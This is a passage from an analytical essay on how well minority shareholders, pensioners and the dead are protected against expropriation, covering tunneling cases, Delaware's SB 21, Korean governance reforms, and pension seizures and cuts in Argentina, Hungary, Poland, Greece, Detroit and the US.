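| 60% | 7 | 5.7 | 61.1 | 37.7 | 1.1 |
| 60% | 1.4 | 28.6 | 65.7 | 28.6 | 5.7 |

Under the weaker law, a controller with 30% gains 17.5 by diverting money, while the other shareholders lose 35. The controller spends the other 17.5 on lawyers, shell companies and the like. A bigger stake restrains the controller under either law, but much more when the law is weak. The pyramid undoes some of that restraint. With k at 1.4, a family that owned 51% directly would divert 35% of profits, but with the 26% it holds through the pyramid, it diverts 53%.

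In the model, the man loses only if the family takes more than he expected when he bought his shares. The founder who first sold the shares bore the expected loss by selling them at a lower price. A founder therefore has good reason to want strict laws before selling shares to the public, and much less reason afterwards.

### What judges have allowed

Johnson and colleagues describe several European cases in which minority shareholders noticed the problem and complained, but judges still let the controlling owner keep what it had taken.

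In France, the Peronnet family shared ownership of a company, SARL Peronnet, with outside investors. The family set up another company of its own, which borrowed money, built a warehouse and leased it to SARL Peronnet. The rent repaid the loan. A minority shareholder argued that SARL Peronnet could have built the warehouse itself. The court ruled for the family because the arrangement had a legitimate business purpose and sales had grown, but it did not consider whether the rent was fair.

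Sarcem, a Swiss firm, owned 51% of Marcilli, an Italian machinery maker, and two men who had sat on Marcilli's board owned the other 49%. The men said that Sarcem forced Marcilli to export only through Sarcem, took too large a markup and paid late. Under Italian law at the time, they could not seek damages without Sarcem's consent, so they asked for a judicial investigation. The court refused because Sarcem's conduct was consistent with a policy for the whole group.

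A Belgian court was slightly tougher on Flambo. Minority shareholders had accused the company of withdrawing a substantial sum from its subsidiary Barro without repaying it. The court made future transfers subject to judicial review but ordered no remedy for past ones.

Volkswagen owned 75% of Audi when it bought out one small shareholder at 145 marks a share, a price based on its own valuation. Two weeks later it paid a bank 220 marks a share for a 14% stake. The German Supreme Court refused to hear the small shareholder's complaint, on the grounds that a controller owed the minority no duty of loyalty.

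Johnson and colleagues chose cases that legal scholars treat as indicative, so the cases show what the law permitted but not how often controllers took advantage of it.

### Measuring tunneling

For *The Law and Economics of Self-Dealing* (2008), Djankov, La Porta and colleagues asked law firms in 72 countries how local law would treat the same imaginary deal between a company and its controlling shareholder. A country scored higher if its rules on disclosure, approval and lawsuits made such a deal easier to prevent or challenge. Countries with higher scores tended to have more developed stock markets. But the scores are based on how lawyers describe the law, and a shareholder with a good legal claim may still wait ten years for a judgment.

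Bertrand, Mehta and Mullainathan (2002) tested whether families that control Indian business groups move money up their pyramids. If a family does this, a boom in the industry of a company near the bottom should raise that company's profits by less than expected, and some of the gain should appear in companies where the family has a larger stake. The researchers found this pattern. If group companies were only helping each other through hard times, money should flow down the pyramid as readily as up.

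The price buyers pay for a controlling stake also shows what they think control is worth. Suppose shares trade at 10 and someone pays 15 each for a controlling 40% of them. The extra 5 a share adds up to 20% of the company's market value, and presumably reflects benefits the buyer doesn't expect to share. Dyck and Zingales (2004) studied such sales in 39 countries between 1990 and 2000 and found an average premium of 14%. Bebchuk and Hamdani list some of the highest, including 65% in Brazil, 58% in the Czech Republic and 37% in Italy. Some buyers may be paying for prestige or influence, so a premium doesn't directly measure theft.

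Of the ways controlling shareholders take money from a company, loans are the easiest to see. Jiang, Lee and Yue (2010) found that controlling shareholders siphoned billions of yuan this way from hundreds of listed Chinese companies between 1996 and 2006. The money typically appeared in the published accounts under "other receivables", where any reader could have noticed it, but that evidently wasn't enough to make the controlling shareholders pay it back.

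La Porta and colleagues tested their model on 539 large companies with controlling shareholders in 27 countries. They measured each company's market value relative to the book value of its assets, a ratio called Tobin's q. The median was 1.37 in countries whose company law comes from English common law and 1.20 in civil law countries, which rely more on written codes. After adjusting for sales growth and the controlling shareholder's stake, q was about 0.28 higher in common law countries. Companies were also worth more when the controlling shareholder had a larger share of the profits, but only slightly. In civil law countries, raising that share from 20% to 30% added about 0.03 to q.

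### Whether legal origins explain the difference

La Porta and his co-authors have argued in several papers that common law protects small shareholders better than civil law does. Johnson and colleagues suggest this is because common law judges can strike down a deal for being unfair, whereas civil law judges mostly ask whether it broke a specific rule, and a well-advised controlling owner can design a deal that breaks no rule.

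The statistical case is weaker than this account suggests. In La Porta and colleagues' data, the effect of common law loses statistical significance once they account for company size. A separate index of shareholder rights gives stronger results, but only when they also include the controller's stake. Holger Spamann (2010) later checked that index against the laws themselves and corrected it for 33 of 46 countries. The corrected index no longer showed a clear advantage for common law.

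The theory also doesn't easily explain why a country's stock market can change a great deal while its legal origin hardly ever changes. Rajan and Zingales (2003) found that in 1913 the French stock market was about twice as large as the American one, relative to the size of each economy. La Porta and colleagues themselves mention that common law countries may protect investors better because corporate owners there have less political influence, which would make politics the cause rather than the type of law.

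The evidence that controlling owners take money from small shareholders seems strong, since it comes from court records, accounts and prices. There is much weaker evidence that a country's legal family determines how much they take.

### What a small shareholder can rely on

Some protections apply before a deal goes through. The company may have to disclose the deal so that outsiders can compare its price with the market's. A committee of directors with no ties to the family can negotiate for the company and reject the deal, though the family may well have chosen those directors. The deal can also require approval from a majority of the minority shareholders who have no interest in it. The man's own vote is still trivial, but the pension funds voting alongside him own the same kind of share, so a price that is fair to them is also fair to him.

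Afterwards he can sue. If the company overpaid by 10 million, his own loss is 1,000, too little to justify going to court. A derivative suit lets one shareholder sue on the company's behalf for the whole 10 million. The money goes back to the company, and a lawyer who expects a fifth of it will take the case without charging him anything. The suit then depends on the lawyer's self-interest rather than the shareholder's. Marcilli's shareholders had no suit of this kind. Derivative suits also give lawyers a reason to bring weak cases, if companies would rather settle than pay for a trial.

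A controlling owner who needs to raise money again has a reason to treat minority shareholders fairly even if no court enforces their rights. Suppose a family controls a company that plans to issue new shares, which would be worth 200 million if the family took nothing. Investors who expect the family to divert 10% of profits will pay 180 million, and those who expect 50% will pay 100 million. If the family were caught looting the company this year and investors raised their estimate from 10% to 50%, next year's share issue would raise 80 million less, and the family might have to abandon a factory it wanted to build. La Porta and colleagues list reputation among the substitutes for legal protection available to the largest firms.

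This restraint is weakest when a company can pay for its investments out of profits, or when the family expects to lose the company anyway, because the family then has less reason to worry about future investors. According to Johnson and colleagues, many controlling shareholders looted their firms during the emerging markets crisis of 1997–98. Countries whose laws restricted this more effectively had milder crises.

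### Delaware makes approval easier

Many large American companies are incorporated in Delaware, so Delaware law governs what their controlling owners can do. Disputes go to the Court of Chancery, whose powers descend from those of the English court that first enforced trusts.

In 1983 the Delaware Supreme Court declared that there was "no 'safe harbor' for such divided loyalties in Delaware", according to its later opinion in *Rutledge v. Clearway Energy Group LLC* (2026). A controller on both sides of a merger had to prove entire fairness, meaning a fair price reached by a fair process. Such cases are expensive to defend because judges seldom dismiss them early. The business judgment rule is much easier on defendants, because judges presume that the directors acted faithfully.

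Companies gradually found ways to get more lenient review in court. By 1994, if either an independent committee or the minority shareholders approved a deal, the plaintiff had to prove it unfair. In 2014 the court held that a buyout approved by both would get business judgment review. The *Match* decision of 2024 made clear that controllers needed both approvals to get that review for other deals too.

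The Delaware General Assembly reversed *Match* a year later with SB 21, *An Act To Amend Title 8 Of The Delaware Code* (2025), which the governor signed on 25 March 2025. Its safe harbours protect controllers and directors from damages and court orders for breach of fiduciary duty. The table covers deals other than buyouts that take a company private. In those buyouts, a controller who wants this protection still needs both approvals.

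| Approval obtained | After *Match* (2024) | After SB 21 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| None | Controller must prove the deal fair | Controller is safe only if the deal is fair |
| Independent committee only | Plaintiff must prove the deal unfair | No damages or court order |
| Minority vote only | Plaintiff must prove the deal unfair | No damages or court order |
| Both | Judges defer to the directors | No damages or court order |

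Requiring approval from both the committee and the minority shareholders could block more bad deals than requiring only one. Take a hypothetical bad deal with a 30% chance of getting past the committee and a 20% chance of getting past the minority shareholders. If the two outcomes are independent, a controller that needs both approvals succeeds 6% of the time. If it needs only one, it can choose the committee and succeed 30% of the time.

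The Act also makes each approval easier to get. A committee needs only two directors whom the board considers disinterested. If a director of a listed company meets the stock exchange's independence test, a plaintiff needs "substantial and particularized facts" to show that the director is not independent, and nomination by the controller is not enough by itself. The minority vote now requires a majority of the votes cast. If outsiders own 490,000 shares and vote 300,000 of them, 150,001 votes are enough, whereas a majority of all their shares would be 245,001.

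Shareholders will also find it harder to notice a bad deal. According to the National Law Review, they can generally inspect formal records such as board minutes, but in most circumstances they can no longer inspect emails and text messages. Someone with less than a third of the votes usually no longer counts as a controller, however much influence he has. Some lawyers think the older, broader definition still applies outside the safe harbours, according to Debevoise's *Delaware Supreme Court Upholds Constitutionality of Statutory Safe Harbor* (2026).

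### The arguments over SB 21

Supporters of the bill argued that uncertain rules were driving companies out of Delaware. Some companies, especially those with controlling shareholders, had moved their legal home to other states or were considering it, according to Fenwick's *Delaware Proposes Significant Amendments to the Delaware General Corporation Law*. The Delaware Senate Democrats published the argument that shareholders would not benefit from Delaware's protections if companies left for "less balanced jurisdictions". The bill passed the Senate 20–0 and the House 32–7.

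Critics thought the bill weakened shareholder protection. A commentary quoted in *Delaware Senate Bill 21* (2025) objected that even for takeovers by a controller, the first draft dropped crucial features of the 2014 test, including the requirement that the committee be fully independent. Fenwick notes that the state bar association, which normally oversees changes to this law, did not draft the bill. Lawmakers also asked the association's corporate law council to recommend legislation, including a cap on lawyers' fees, which could make lawyers less willing to take shareholder cases.

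About seven months after the Act took effect, Mirvis (2025) wrote that it had restored Delaware's traditional respect for properly approved deals and caused no discernible havoc. This is weak evidence because, if the critics are right, the harm will be somewhat worse prices in unchallenged deals, and nobody would notice that within seven months.

The supporters' point about companies leaving is more serious, but it also shows how weak the small shareholder's position is. A family with most of the votes can usually move the company to another state, while a small shareholder can only sell his shares. Delaware earns money from the companies that stay, so it has a reason to offer controllers rules they like.

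Thomas Rutledge, a shareholder in Clearway Energy, challenged SB 21 in court. He said Clearway had paid too much when it bought an asset related to an Idaho wind project from its majority shareholder for $117 million. A committee that the board considered independent had reportedly approved the deal, but the minority shareholders had not voted on it. Rutledge sued about six weeks after the governor signed SB 21. The law also covered earlier deals unless a lawsuit was already pending on 17 February 2025.

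Rutledge argued that the legislature could not take away the Court of Chancery's power to grant remedies or a claim he already had. On 27 February 2026 the Delaware Supreme Court unanimously rejected both arguments. It held that Chancery could still hear his case and decide whether the deal qualified for a safe harbour, and that lawmakers had only changed the standard for judging the deal. The justices doubted that he had lost any property right, since he had merely expected the old law to continue. They did not decide whether Clearway had overpaid.

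This is reasonable as constitutional law, because legislatures often change the rules for companies. But a right to sue has little economic value if the court cannot award anything. Someone who bought shares while *Match* was in force may have paid for a protection that no longer exists, though *Match* was only a year old.

### South Korea strengthens directors' duties

South Korea changed its law in the opposite direction in the same year. The government hoped that better protection for minority shareholders would raise share prices. Families there control large conglomerates, called chaebol, through cross-shareholdings, often without a majority stake (AFP 2025). In a study of 18 countries that Bebchuk and Hamdani cite, control of a South Korean company was worth 48% of the firm's value, the highest figure they list.

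Parliament passed a first bill in March 2025 over strong objections from business leaders (KED Global, *Parliament passes bill to expand boards' fiduciary duties*, 2025). A presidential veto stopped it in April, and parliament passed a revised version on 3 July.

Directors now owe a duty of loyalty to shareholders as well as to the company, and must treat all shareholders equitably. The duty to shareholders matters because some expropriation does not hurt the company. When a company sells cheap new shares to the controlling family, it gains cash, and only the other shareholders lose. Justice Ministry guidelines from February 2026 still protect directors who make an informed decision in good faith and without self-dealing (Park, Cho and colleagues, *Corporate Governance 2026*, 2026). Much will therefore depend on how judges apply the new duty.

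A second amendment, passed in August 2025, stops companies with assets of at least 2 trillion won from opting out of cumulative voting. Under this system, shareholders can put all their votes for directors behind one candidate. A group with just over a tenth of the votes can be sure of winning a seat if nine are up for election, but it needs more than a fifth if the board has only four seats. A group with 15% of the votes can therefore lose its guaranteed seat if the company shrinks the board.

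Some companies have done this or changed directors' terms, according to *Korea tightens corporate governance disclosure rules to strengthen shareholder protections* (Park, 2026). Regulators responded in November 2026 by requiring companies to explain such changes and their effect on cumulative voting. The rule covers all 826 companies on Korea's main stock market but doesn't forbid the changes.

Limits on large shareholders' voting rights can also help the people already in charge. In September 2026, the chairman of Korea Zinc was fighting the investment firm MBK Partners and its ally Young Poong for control of the board. His side won an audit committee seat in a vote where the law capped major shareholders' voting rights at 3%, which left his side with 12 of the 19 board seats (Park (2026), in *Korea Zinc chairman's camp strengthens board control after winning audit committee seat*).

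## Pension claims protected by voters, and the cases where they were cut

A retired widow's vote protects her better than a small shareholder's vote protects him, but she needs it less if her pension is property that a court will defend rather than something closer to a government policy.

### What a pensioner owns

A funded personal account holds shares, bonds and other assets that a worker bought with her contributions. She owns them, usually as units in a fund, and bears the loss if markets fall or the manager charges too much.

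An employer that promises a pension of, say, 1,500 a month for life owes a debt, and it normally builds up a separate fund to pay it. If the fund runs short, the employer must make up the difference. If the employer then goes bankrupt, the pensioner becomes one of its creditors. A US federal agency insures most such pensions from private companies, up to a limit, but not those from states and cities.

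Most state pensions are pay-as-you-go, meaning the government pays today's pensioners from today's workers' contributions rather than from assets set aside in the pensioners' names. Pensioners have a right to whatever the law currently provides, and lawmakers can change the law.

The U.S. Supreme Court explained how limited that right is in *Flemming v. Nestor* (1960). Ephram Nestor, a Bulgarian immigrant, paid taxes into Social Security, the main American state pension, from 1936 until he retired in 1955. A 1954 law ended the benefits of people deported on certain grounds. In 1956 the government deported Nestor for having belonged to the Communist Party in the 1930s and stopped his pension, which the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, puts at $55.60 a month. A district judge ruled that this had deprived him of an accrued property right.

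The Supreme Court reversed that ruling by five votes to four. Justice Harlan, writing for the majority, contrasted Nestor with the holder of an annuity, who has a contract and receives an income that depends on the premiums she has paid. A worker covered by Social Security has no contract, and his benefit depends on his earnings record rather than on the tax he has paid. From the beginning, Congress had also reserved the right to alter or repeal any part of the programme. Harlan thought that if benefits counted as accrued property, the system could not adjust to changing conditions.

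Under the decision, courts can still strike down a cut that is patently arbitrary and has no rational justification. The majority thought Nestor's loss of benefits was rationally justified because money paid to somebody abroad does not support spending in the United States. It did not matter to them whether Congress had this reason in mind. The U.S. Supreme Court repeated the rule in 1971, in a case about disability benefits.

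Courts require fair procedure when an official stops one person's benefit, so a widow can appeal if the agency miscalculates her pension. But if Congress cuts everyone's pension by a fifth, she has to rely on her vote.

### Why pension cuts are unpopular

Pensioners are a minority of voters, so they need allies. Many of these are workers who expect to retire.

Suppose a government proposes to cut every pension by 1,200 a year. People work from 25 to 65 and draw a pension until 85, with equal numbers at every age, so there are two workers for each pensioner and the cut would save each worker 600 a year in tax. Everyone votes and discounts future money at 3% a year. The pensioners, a third of the voters, all lose. A worker aged 50 also loses, because 15 years of lower taxes are worth less to her than 20 years of a higher pension. The break-even age is about 43, so the 69% of voters who are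 older than that are better off without the cut.

This majority depends on workers believing that the pension will still be there when they retire. If they think the chance of that is 50%, the break-even age rises to about 53, and 54% of voters oppose the cut. If they think it is 25%, opposition falls to 45% and the cut passes.

Older people vote more than younger ones. *Self-Interest, Social Security, and the Distinctive Participation Patterns of Senior Citizens* (Campbell, 2002) reports a 1996 survey in which Americans aged 65 and over were 7% more likely to vote than those aged 35 to 64, and 27% more likely than those under 35. They were also the most likely to give money to a campaign.

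Older Americans were once the least politically active age group. Campbell argues in *How Social Security Encourages Older Americans to Be Active Citizens* that the pension changed this. It gave them a steady income and let them retire, so they had time for politics. It also gave them a large, visible stake in what the government did, and gave people with little else in common a shared interest that parties and groups such as AARP could appeal to. By the early 1980s they were voting, donating and writing to officials more than younger adults.

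The best evidence for this account comes from comparing rich and poor pensioners. In 1992, the poorest fifth of older Americans got 82% of their income from Social Security and the richest fifth got 18%, so poorer pensioners had more to lose. Although political activity normally rises with income, Campbell found in a 1990 survey that poorer pensioners were more likely than richer ones to have contacted an official about their benefits. The pattern was weaker for voting and donations, as expected, since people vote for many reasons but usually write a letter about one issue.

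In 1981 the Reagan administration tried to cut benefits for early retirees and delay cost-of-living increases. Older people sent Congress large numbers of letters in protest, and the administration dropped the plan. Two decades later, older people fought George W. Bush's proposal to move part of Social Security into private accounts, and that plan failed too.

Retirees have not always prevented cuts. In 1983, when Social Security's retirement fund was months from running out, Congress delayed a cost-of-living increase by six months, began to tax some benefits and raised the age for a full pension from 65 to 67. People who had already retired lost relatively little. The higher age did not affect anyone until 2000, and most of the people it affected were under 45 when the law passed, some of them too young to vote.

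### Do pensions depend on democracy?

*Social Security and Democracy* (Mulligan, Gil and Sala-i-Martin, 2002) compared countries with similar economies and populations and found almost no difference in pension spending between democracies and dictatorships. If anything, democracies spent slightly less of their national income, and their pension budgets grew a little more slowly. We would expect democracies to spend more if votes were the main protection for pensions.

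In *Gerontocracy, Retirement, and Social Security* (1999), Mulligan and Sala-i-Martin suggest why older people do well even where votes count for little. Lobbying, marching and attending meetings all take time, and an hour of a retired person's time costs less in lost wages than an hour of a worker's, so retired people can apply more political pressure. A pension that encourages people to stop working increases this advantage. Older people also benefit because nearly everybody expects to be old one day, while few steelworkers expect to become farmers.

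*Social Security, Retirement, and the Single-Mindedness of the Electorate* (Mulligan and Sala-i-Martin, 2003) presents a later version of the theory that includes elections again. In this version, workers divide their political effort between the interests of their age group and those of their occupation. A 40-year-old nurse, for example, cares about hospital pay as well as her future pension. Retired people no longer have an occupation to defend, so they can put all their effort into pensions.

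Other explanations for public pensions involve no political struggle. *Social Security in Theory and Practice (II)* (Mulligan and Sala-i-Martin, 1999) reports that 166 countries had some kind of public old-age pension by 1999. Such pensions may be so common because they solve a problem that markets handle badly and that a dictator might also want solved, such as poverty among people who did not save.

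The comparison of democracies and dictatorships is a serious objection to the idea that pensions exist because pensioners vote. It is a weaker objection to Campbell's account, which concerns whether pensioners in one democracy could block particular cuts, because a pension budget can be average in size and still be very hard to cut. Elections do not guarantee that pensions are safe, though, since all five of the following losses happened in countries with competitive elections.

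### Five losses

| | Type of claim | Sum involved | What the owners got |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argentina, 2008 | Personal accounts | About $30 billion | A promised state pension at least as good |
| Hungary, 2010 | Personal accounts | About $14 billion | State pension rights, and any real investment gains in cash |
| Poland, 2014 | Personal accounts | $33 billion to $50 billion | Credits in a state scheme |
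| Greece, from 2010 | State pensions | About €10 billion a year by 2013 | Partial repayment of some cuts in 2020 |
| Detroit, 2013–14 | Employer's promise | $3.1 billion pension shortfall and $4.3 billion of health cover | Most of the pensions, little of the health cover |

The figures for Argentina and Hungary come from Malnight's *Coalitions, Institutions, and Nationalizations*. Social Protection for All's *Reversing Pension Privatization* (2018), which strongly criticizes private pension systems, gives lower figures of $25.5 billion for Argentina and $11 billion for Hungary. It puts the Polish transfer at about $33 billion, but Polish funds handed over 153 billion zloty, then worth about $50 billion.

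### Argentina, Hungary and Poland take over private accounts

Between 1981 and 2014, thirty countries replaced all or part of their state pension with compulsory private accounts, often on the World Bank's advice. By 2018, eighteen of them had wholly or partly reversed the change.

Argentina introduced its private pension accounts in 1994. It defaulted on its government debt after the crisis of 2001–02, and some bondholders refused the settlement it offered in 2005, so it could not borrow cheaply abroad. This mattered little while exports boomed, but in 2008 demand for them slumped, the budget surplus shrank and large debt payments were coming due. Angelaki and Carrera (2015), in *Radical pension reforms after the crisis*, conclude that the government took over the accounts mainly because it needed money quickly.

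The government said instead that it was rescuing savers, whose funds had lost 19% of their value in a year. But about 55% of the money was in government bonds, which had fallen partly because investors distrusted the government's policies.

A law of 22 articles moved every account and all the assets into the state system. Congress debated it for three weeks and passed it with 68% of the vote in the lower house and 72% in the Senate. The transfer brought in about 9.5% of a year's national income. It also saved the government $313 million in bond payments due to the private funds that December.

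Members received no cash. The law guaranteed them a state pension equal to or better than the one their private fund would have paid, but did not say how to compare the two. Mesa Lago (2014), in *Reversing pension privatization*, thinks the comparison is hardly possible. Nobody can say what a 35-year-old's closed account would have been worth thirty years later, so she would find it very hard to prove that the state had broken its promise.

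Hungary's government had more trouble with the European Union than with bondholders. In the spring of 2010 the new prime minister, Viktor Orbán, asked the European Commission for permission to run a larger deficit, and the Commission refused. *From democratic to authoritarian populism* (Ádám and Simonovits 2017) describes the pension takeover later that year as the simplest way for the government to make more room in its budget. The takeover cut the annual deficit by 1.3% of national income and made it possible to reduce the public debt by about 10%.

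Hungarians could formally choose to keep their private pension accounts. Employees paid 10% of their wages in pension contributions and employers paid another 24%, but the employer's share would no longer earn any state pension for members who stayed in the private system. About 97% of members gave up their accounts. Those whose investments had beaten inflation received the gain above inflation in cash, on average about 7% of their capital.

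The 3% who refused owned 10% of the money, so their accounts were more than three times the average size. According to Ádám and Simonovits, they sued successfully, and within a year parliament restored their right to earn a full state pension. But they could no longer pay into their private accounts. Mesa Lago, writing about Argentina and Hungary together, mentions only a few lawsuits, all unsuccessful, so it is unclear how much the courts contributed to the change.

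Poland also wanted to reduce its official debt. In February 2014 the state made the private pension funds hand over their government bonds, about half of everything they held, and cancelled the bonds. It credited each member with a matching sum in a notional account, a record of contributions that grows at a rate set by law and is not backed by assets. Poland's Constitutional Tribunal upheld the transfer in 2015.

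Polish members could choose to keep sending some of their future contributions to a private fund. Anyone who did nothing went back to the state system, and the government banned the funds from advertising. More than 80% of workers went back, according to *Another Look at Causes and Consequences of Pension Privatization Reform Reversals* (Altiparmakov, 2018). In Slovakia and Bulgaria, where people who did nothing stayed in the private system, most stayed. The Polish figure is therefore poor evidence that workers approved of the change.

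There were no large protests in Argentina or Hungary, and voters in both countries re-elected the government at the next general election. Most members were years from retirement, so nobody's monthly income fell. Argentina's main union federation had opposed the private system from the start and supported its closure. Foreign-owned firms managed about 68% of the money in Argentina and 63% in Hungary, and their foreign owners could not vote.

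Malnight attributes the takeovers to unusually strong governing coalitions in both countries that were suspicious of global markets. Writing before 2014, he contrasted them with Poland, which had left its accounts intact. But Poland's government, which was friendly to markets and the European Union, soon took half the money. Pressure to reduce debt seems to explain all three cases better than the type of coalition.

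### The case for closing the private systems

Private accounts were expensive. In Argentina, fees and insurance premiums in 2007 equalled 52% of the money that reached workers' accounts. In Hungary, costs peaked that year at 14.5% of contributions.

Altiparmakov's more basic objection is that much of a private pension is still a claim on future taxpayers. Suppose 100 of a worker's contributions go into a private fund instead of the state system. The state still has to pay today's pensioners, so it borrows the missing 100 by selling bonds, and the fund spends 60 of the worker's 100 on those bonds. For that 60, the worker has a claim on future taxpayers, as she did before, but she now pays a manager to look after it. Funds in Hungary, Poland, Croatia, Romania and Macedonia held about 60% of their assets in domestic government bonds. Average Eastern European fees would take about a fifth of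 a worker's savings over a career.

A balanced pay-as-you-go system can give contributors a return equal to economic growth, so a private account does better only if it earns more than that after fees. On average, Eastern Europe's private pension funds earned 2.9% a year above inflation from their start until the end of 2007, while their economies grew by 6.5%. Hungary's funds earned 1.6% a year up to 2010, while the economy grew by 2.4%, and Mesa Lago puts their real return below zero.

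Poland's pension funds returned 5.1% a year up to 2014, compared with growth of 3.7%. But Altiparmakov argues that workers would have earned about half a percentage point more in the state's notional accounts. He concludes that closing a system like Poland's can help the government now without making future pensions less affordable.

This is a good argument about cost, and it shows that the sums in the table overstate what savers lost. Someone who gives up an account of 10,000 for a state promise worth 9,000 has lost 1,000. But it is hard to know what the promise is worth, because the government can change it. Altiparmakov, in defending the European Union's debt rules, notes that pension promises rank below government bonds and are easier for a government to manage. A government that misses a bond payment is in default, but it can reduce a pension without defaulting by rewriting the formula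 for annual increases.

Hungary's government later ended the partial link between pensions and wages, so pensions grew more slowly. Then, from 2013 to 2016, a period that included an election, it raised them in line with official inflation forecasts that were far too high, and their real value rose by 8.4%.

The defence also does not justify how the governments acted. Hungary could have offered the exchange without penalising people who refused it. Estonia's funds charged some of the highest fees in the region and earned only 0.3% a year above inflation, but the government cut its contributions to private accounts in 2009 and restored them once its budget had recovered.

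### Greece cuts pensions already in payment

The Greek government cut pensions that retirees were already receiving. Before the crisis, the system was generous on paper, with an average pension of nearly 100% of previous earnings. Officials projected that its cost would double to 24% of national income by 2060.

In late 2009 the Greek government admitted that its deficit was several times larger than it had reported. Lenders demanded ever higher interest, and in May 2010 Greece accepted a €110 billion rescue from the European Union and the International Monetary Fund. Both required pension cuts in return, and the Greek parliament passed them as ordinary laws.

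Greek pensioners had received 14 monthly payments a year. The government abolished the last two and replaced them with a flat €800 a year for people with pensions under €2,500 a month. Someone on €1,000 a month went from €14,000 a year to €12,800, a cut of almost 9%. The government also froze pension increases for three years. Under a second rescue in 2012, it cut main pensions above €1,300 a month by 12% and many supplementary pensions by 10% to 20%.

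Angelaki and Carrera cite estimates that pension spending fell from €33 billion in 2009 to €22.5 billion in 2013. The average gross pension fell about 31%, from €1,350 a month to €927, though the two figures come from different sources and may not be fully comparable.

Greek voters turned against the socialist party that had accepted the first rescue, and its share of the vote fell from 44% in 2009 to 13% in May 2012. In January 2015 they elected a left-wing party that had promised to end austerity. The new government still needed money from foreign lenders, over whom pensioners had no vote, and it too cut pensions the following year.

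Greek pensioners had some success in court. In 2015 the country's highest administrative court ruled the 2012 pension cuts unconstitutional, although it had upheld those of 2010. In 2020 the government paid pensioners about €1.4 billion for eleven months of the unlawful cuts to their main pensions, a small part of what they had lost since 2010.

The government bonds held by Greek pension funds lost almost half their value when Greece restructured its debt in 2012. The average pension fell by less, so putting pension money into government bonds would not have protected it.

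### Detroit's bankruptcy

A retired Detroit bus mechanic seemed to have a much stronger claim than a Greek pensioner, because Michigan's constitution makes public employees' pensions a contractual obligation and forbids the state and its cities to reduce them.

Detroit had lost more than half its population since 1950, and much of its tax revenue. In July 2013 it filed for bankruptcy with about $18 billion of debts and other obligations. That December a federal judge, Steven Rhodes, ruled that bankruptcy law allowed the city to cut pensions despite their protection in the state constitution. He reasoned that pensions were contracts, which a bankruptcy court could alter like any others.

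The city's voters had little say in the decision to file. Michigan's governor had appointed an emergency manager, Kevyn Orr, who took over most of the powers of the mayor and council and made that decision. Michigan's voters had rejected an earlier emergency manager law in a November 2012 referendum, but within weeks the legislature passed a similar one and attached some spending to it, which under Michigan law protected it from another referendum.

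Detroit's retirees could vote on the city's bankruptcy plan as creditors. The city owned a valuable art collection, which other creditors wanted it to sell. Charitable foundations, the state and the art museum offered the equivalent of $816 million over twenty years to support the pensions, on condition that the art stayed in Detroit. If the retirees rejected the plan, they would lose this money, and the pensions of general city workers would be cut by up to 27%. The retirees accepted the plan by a large majority.

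Retired police officers and firefighters kept their full basic pension and a reduced annual increase. Other city workers lost 4.5% of their pension and all future annual increases. Some also had to repay interest that the city said it had wrongly credited to their savings, which took their total loss to as much as 20%.

The lost increases will cost many retirees more than the 4.5% cut. A pension of $19,000 a year would have grown by 2.25% of the original amount each year, reaching about $23,300 after ten years. With the cut and no increases, it will stay at about $18,100, which is 22% lower. Retirees did worst on health insurance, which the state constitution did not protect. The city replaced about $4.3 billion in health insurance obligations with trusts worth $450 million.

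Even so, pensioners did far better than some of the city's financial creditors, who recovered about 14 cents on the dollar. The difference came largely from outside money, and few other bankrupt cities have an art collection that donors would pay so much to save.

### The shortfall in Social Security

American pensioners face a possible cut in 2032. Social Security spends more than it collects and covers the difference from reserves built up in earlier decades. The reserves fell by $160 billion in 2025, to $2.56 trillion. According to the Social Security Administration's *Social Security Board of Trustees* (2026), the fund that pays retirees and survivors will run out in the fourth quarter of 2032, and its income will then cover 78% of benefits.

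By law the programme can pay benefits only from its funds, so pensions will fall by 22% unless Congress acts. A widow who receives 2,000 a month would lose 440 a month, or 52,800 over ten years, equal to about a quarter of her savings of 200,000. If Congress let the retirement fund draw on the separate disability fund, the money would last until 2034, after which the programme could pay 83% of benefits. The Social Security Trustees' *2026 OASDI Trustees Report* (2026) projects that this share would fall to about 65% by 2100.

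The five losses suggest that votes protect pensioners poorly in two situations. The first is when the government cannot borrow, as in Argentina, Greece and Detroit. It must then cut something else immediately if it spares pensions, and people outside the electorate may control the money. The second is when the people who lose out are still far from retirement. Argentine and Hungarian workers gave up their accounts with little protest, whereas Greek pensioners, who lost monthly income, helped to destroy a governing party.

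These cases cannot show how often votes fail to protect pensions, because they leave out the cuts that governments were afraid to propose. The pattern is still plausible, and it fits the American record. Congress abandoned cuts to existing benefits in 1981, and in 1983 it put most of the burden on future retirees.

A sudden 22% cut to Social Security benefits in 2032 looks unlikely because the United States can still borrow heavily and Congress answers to the people who would lose. The retirement fund pays most of the programme's 70 million beneficiaries, and they would all see the cut in the same month. This protection would weaken if politicians came to need voters less, for example because of AI.

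Pensioners' organisations have mostly had to stop new laws, as in 1981, but they need one to prevent the cut to Social Security benefits that would otherwise come in 2032. A bill changing Social Security normally needs 60 of the 100 votes in the Senate, so a minority can block any particular solution. Closing a 17% funding gap at today's costs would take about $270 billion a year, or nearly $1,500 from each of the 185 million people who pay into the system.

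Older voters' influence can also worsen a pension program's deficit. A tax law passed in July 2025 gave people over 65 a temporary extra deduction, which reduces the tax they pay on their Social Security benefits. That tax goes into the program's trust funds, so the Social Security Trustees expect the funds to receive less. The Trustees also lowered their forecast of the birth rate, which increased the projected long-term deficit more than the tax law did.

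The trustees want Congress to act soon so that it can phase in changes. If it waits until the reserves are nearly gone, it could still spare people already retired, but only by imposing larger tax rises or benefit cuts on everyone else.

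## Property left by the dead: perpetual trusts, endowments and bequests

Unlike retirees, who can vote against a politician who wants to cut their pensions, the dead cannot notice a loss, complain or vote, yet their instructions govern large sums. Klick and Sitkoff (2008), in *Agency Costs, Charitable Trusts, and Corporate Control*, put the assets of American charities at roughly $2.4 trillion. Some of those assets are in endowments, funds that a charity invests so it can spend the returns. NBER's *Investment Returns of Nonprofit Endowments* counts about 40,000 endowments.

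Dead-hand control is the control people keep over property after death through the terms of a trust, gift or will. The dead no longer own the property, which passes to heirs, trustees or charities, so their instructions remain in effect only as long as living people have reasons to follow them.

### Who enforces a dead person's instructions

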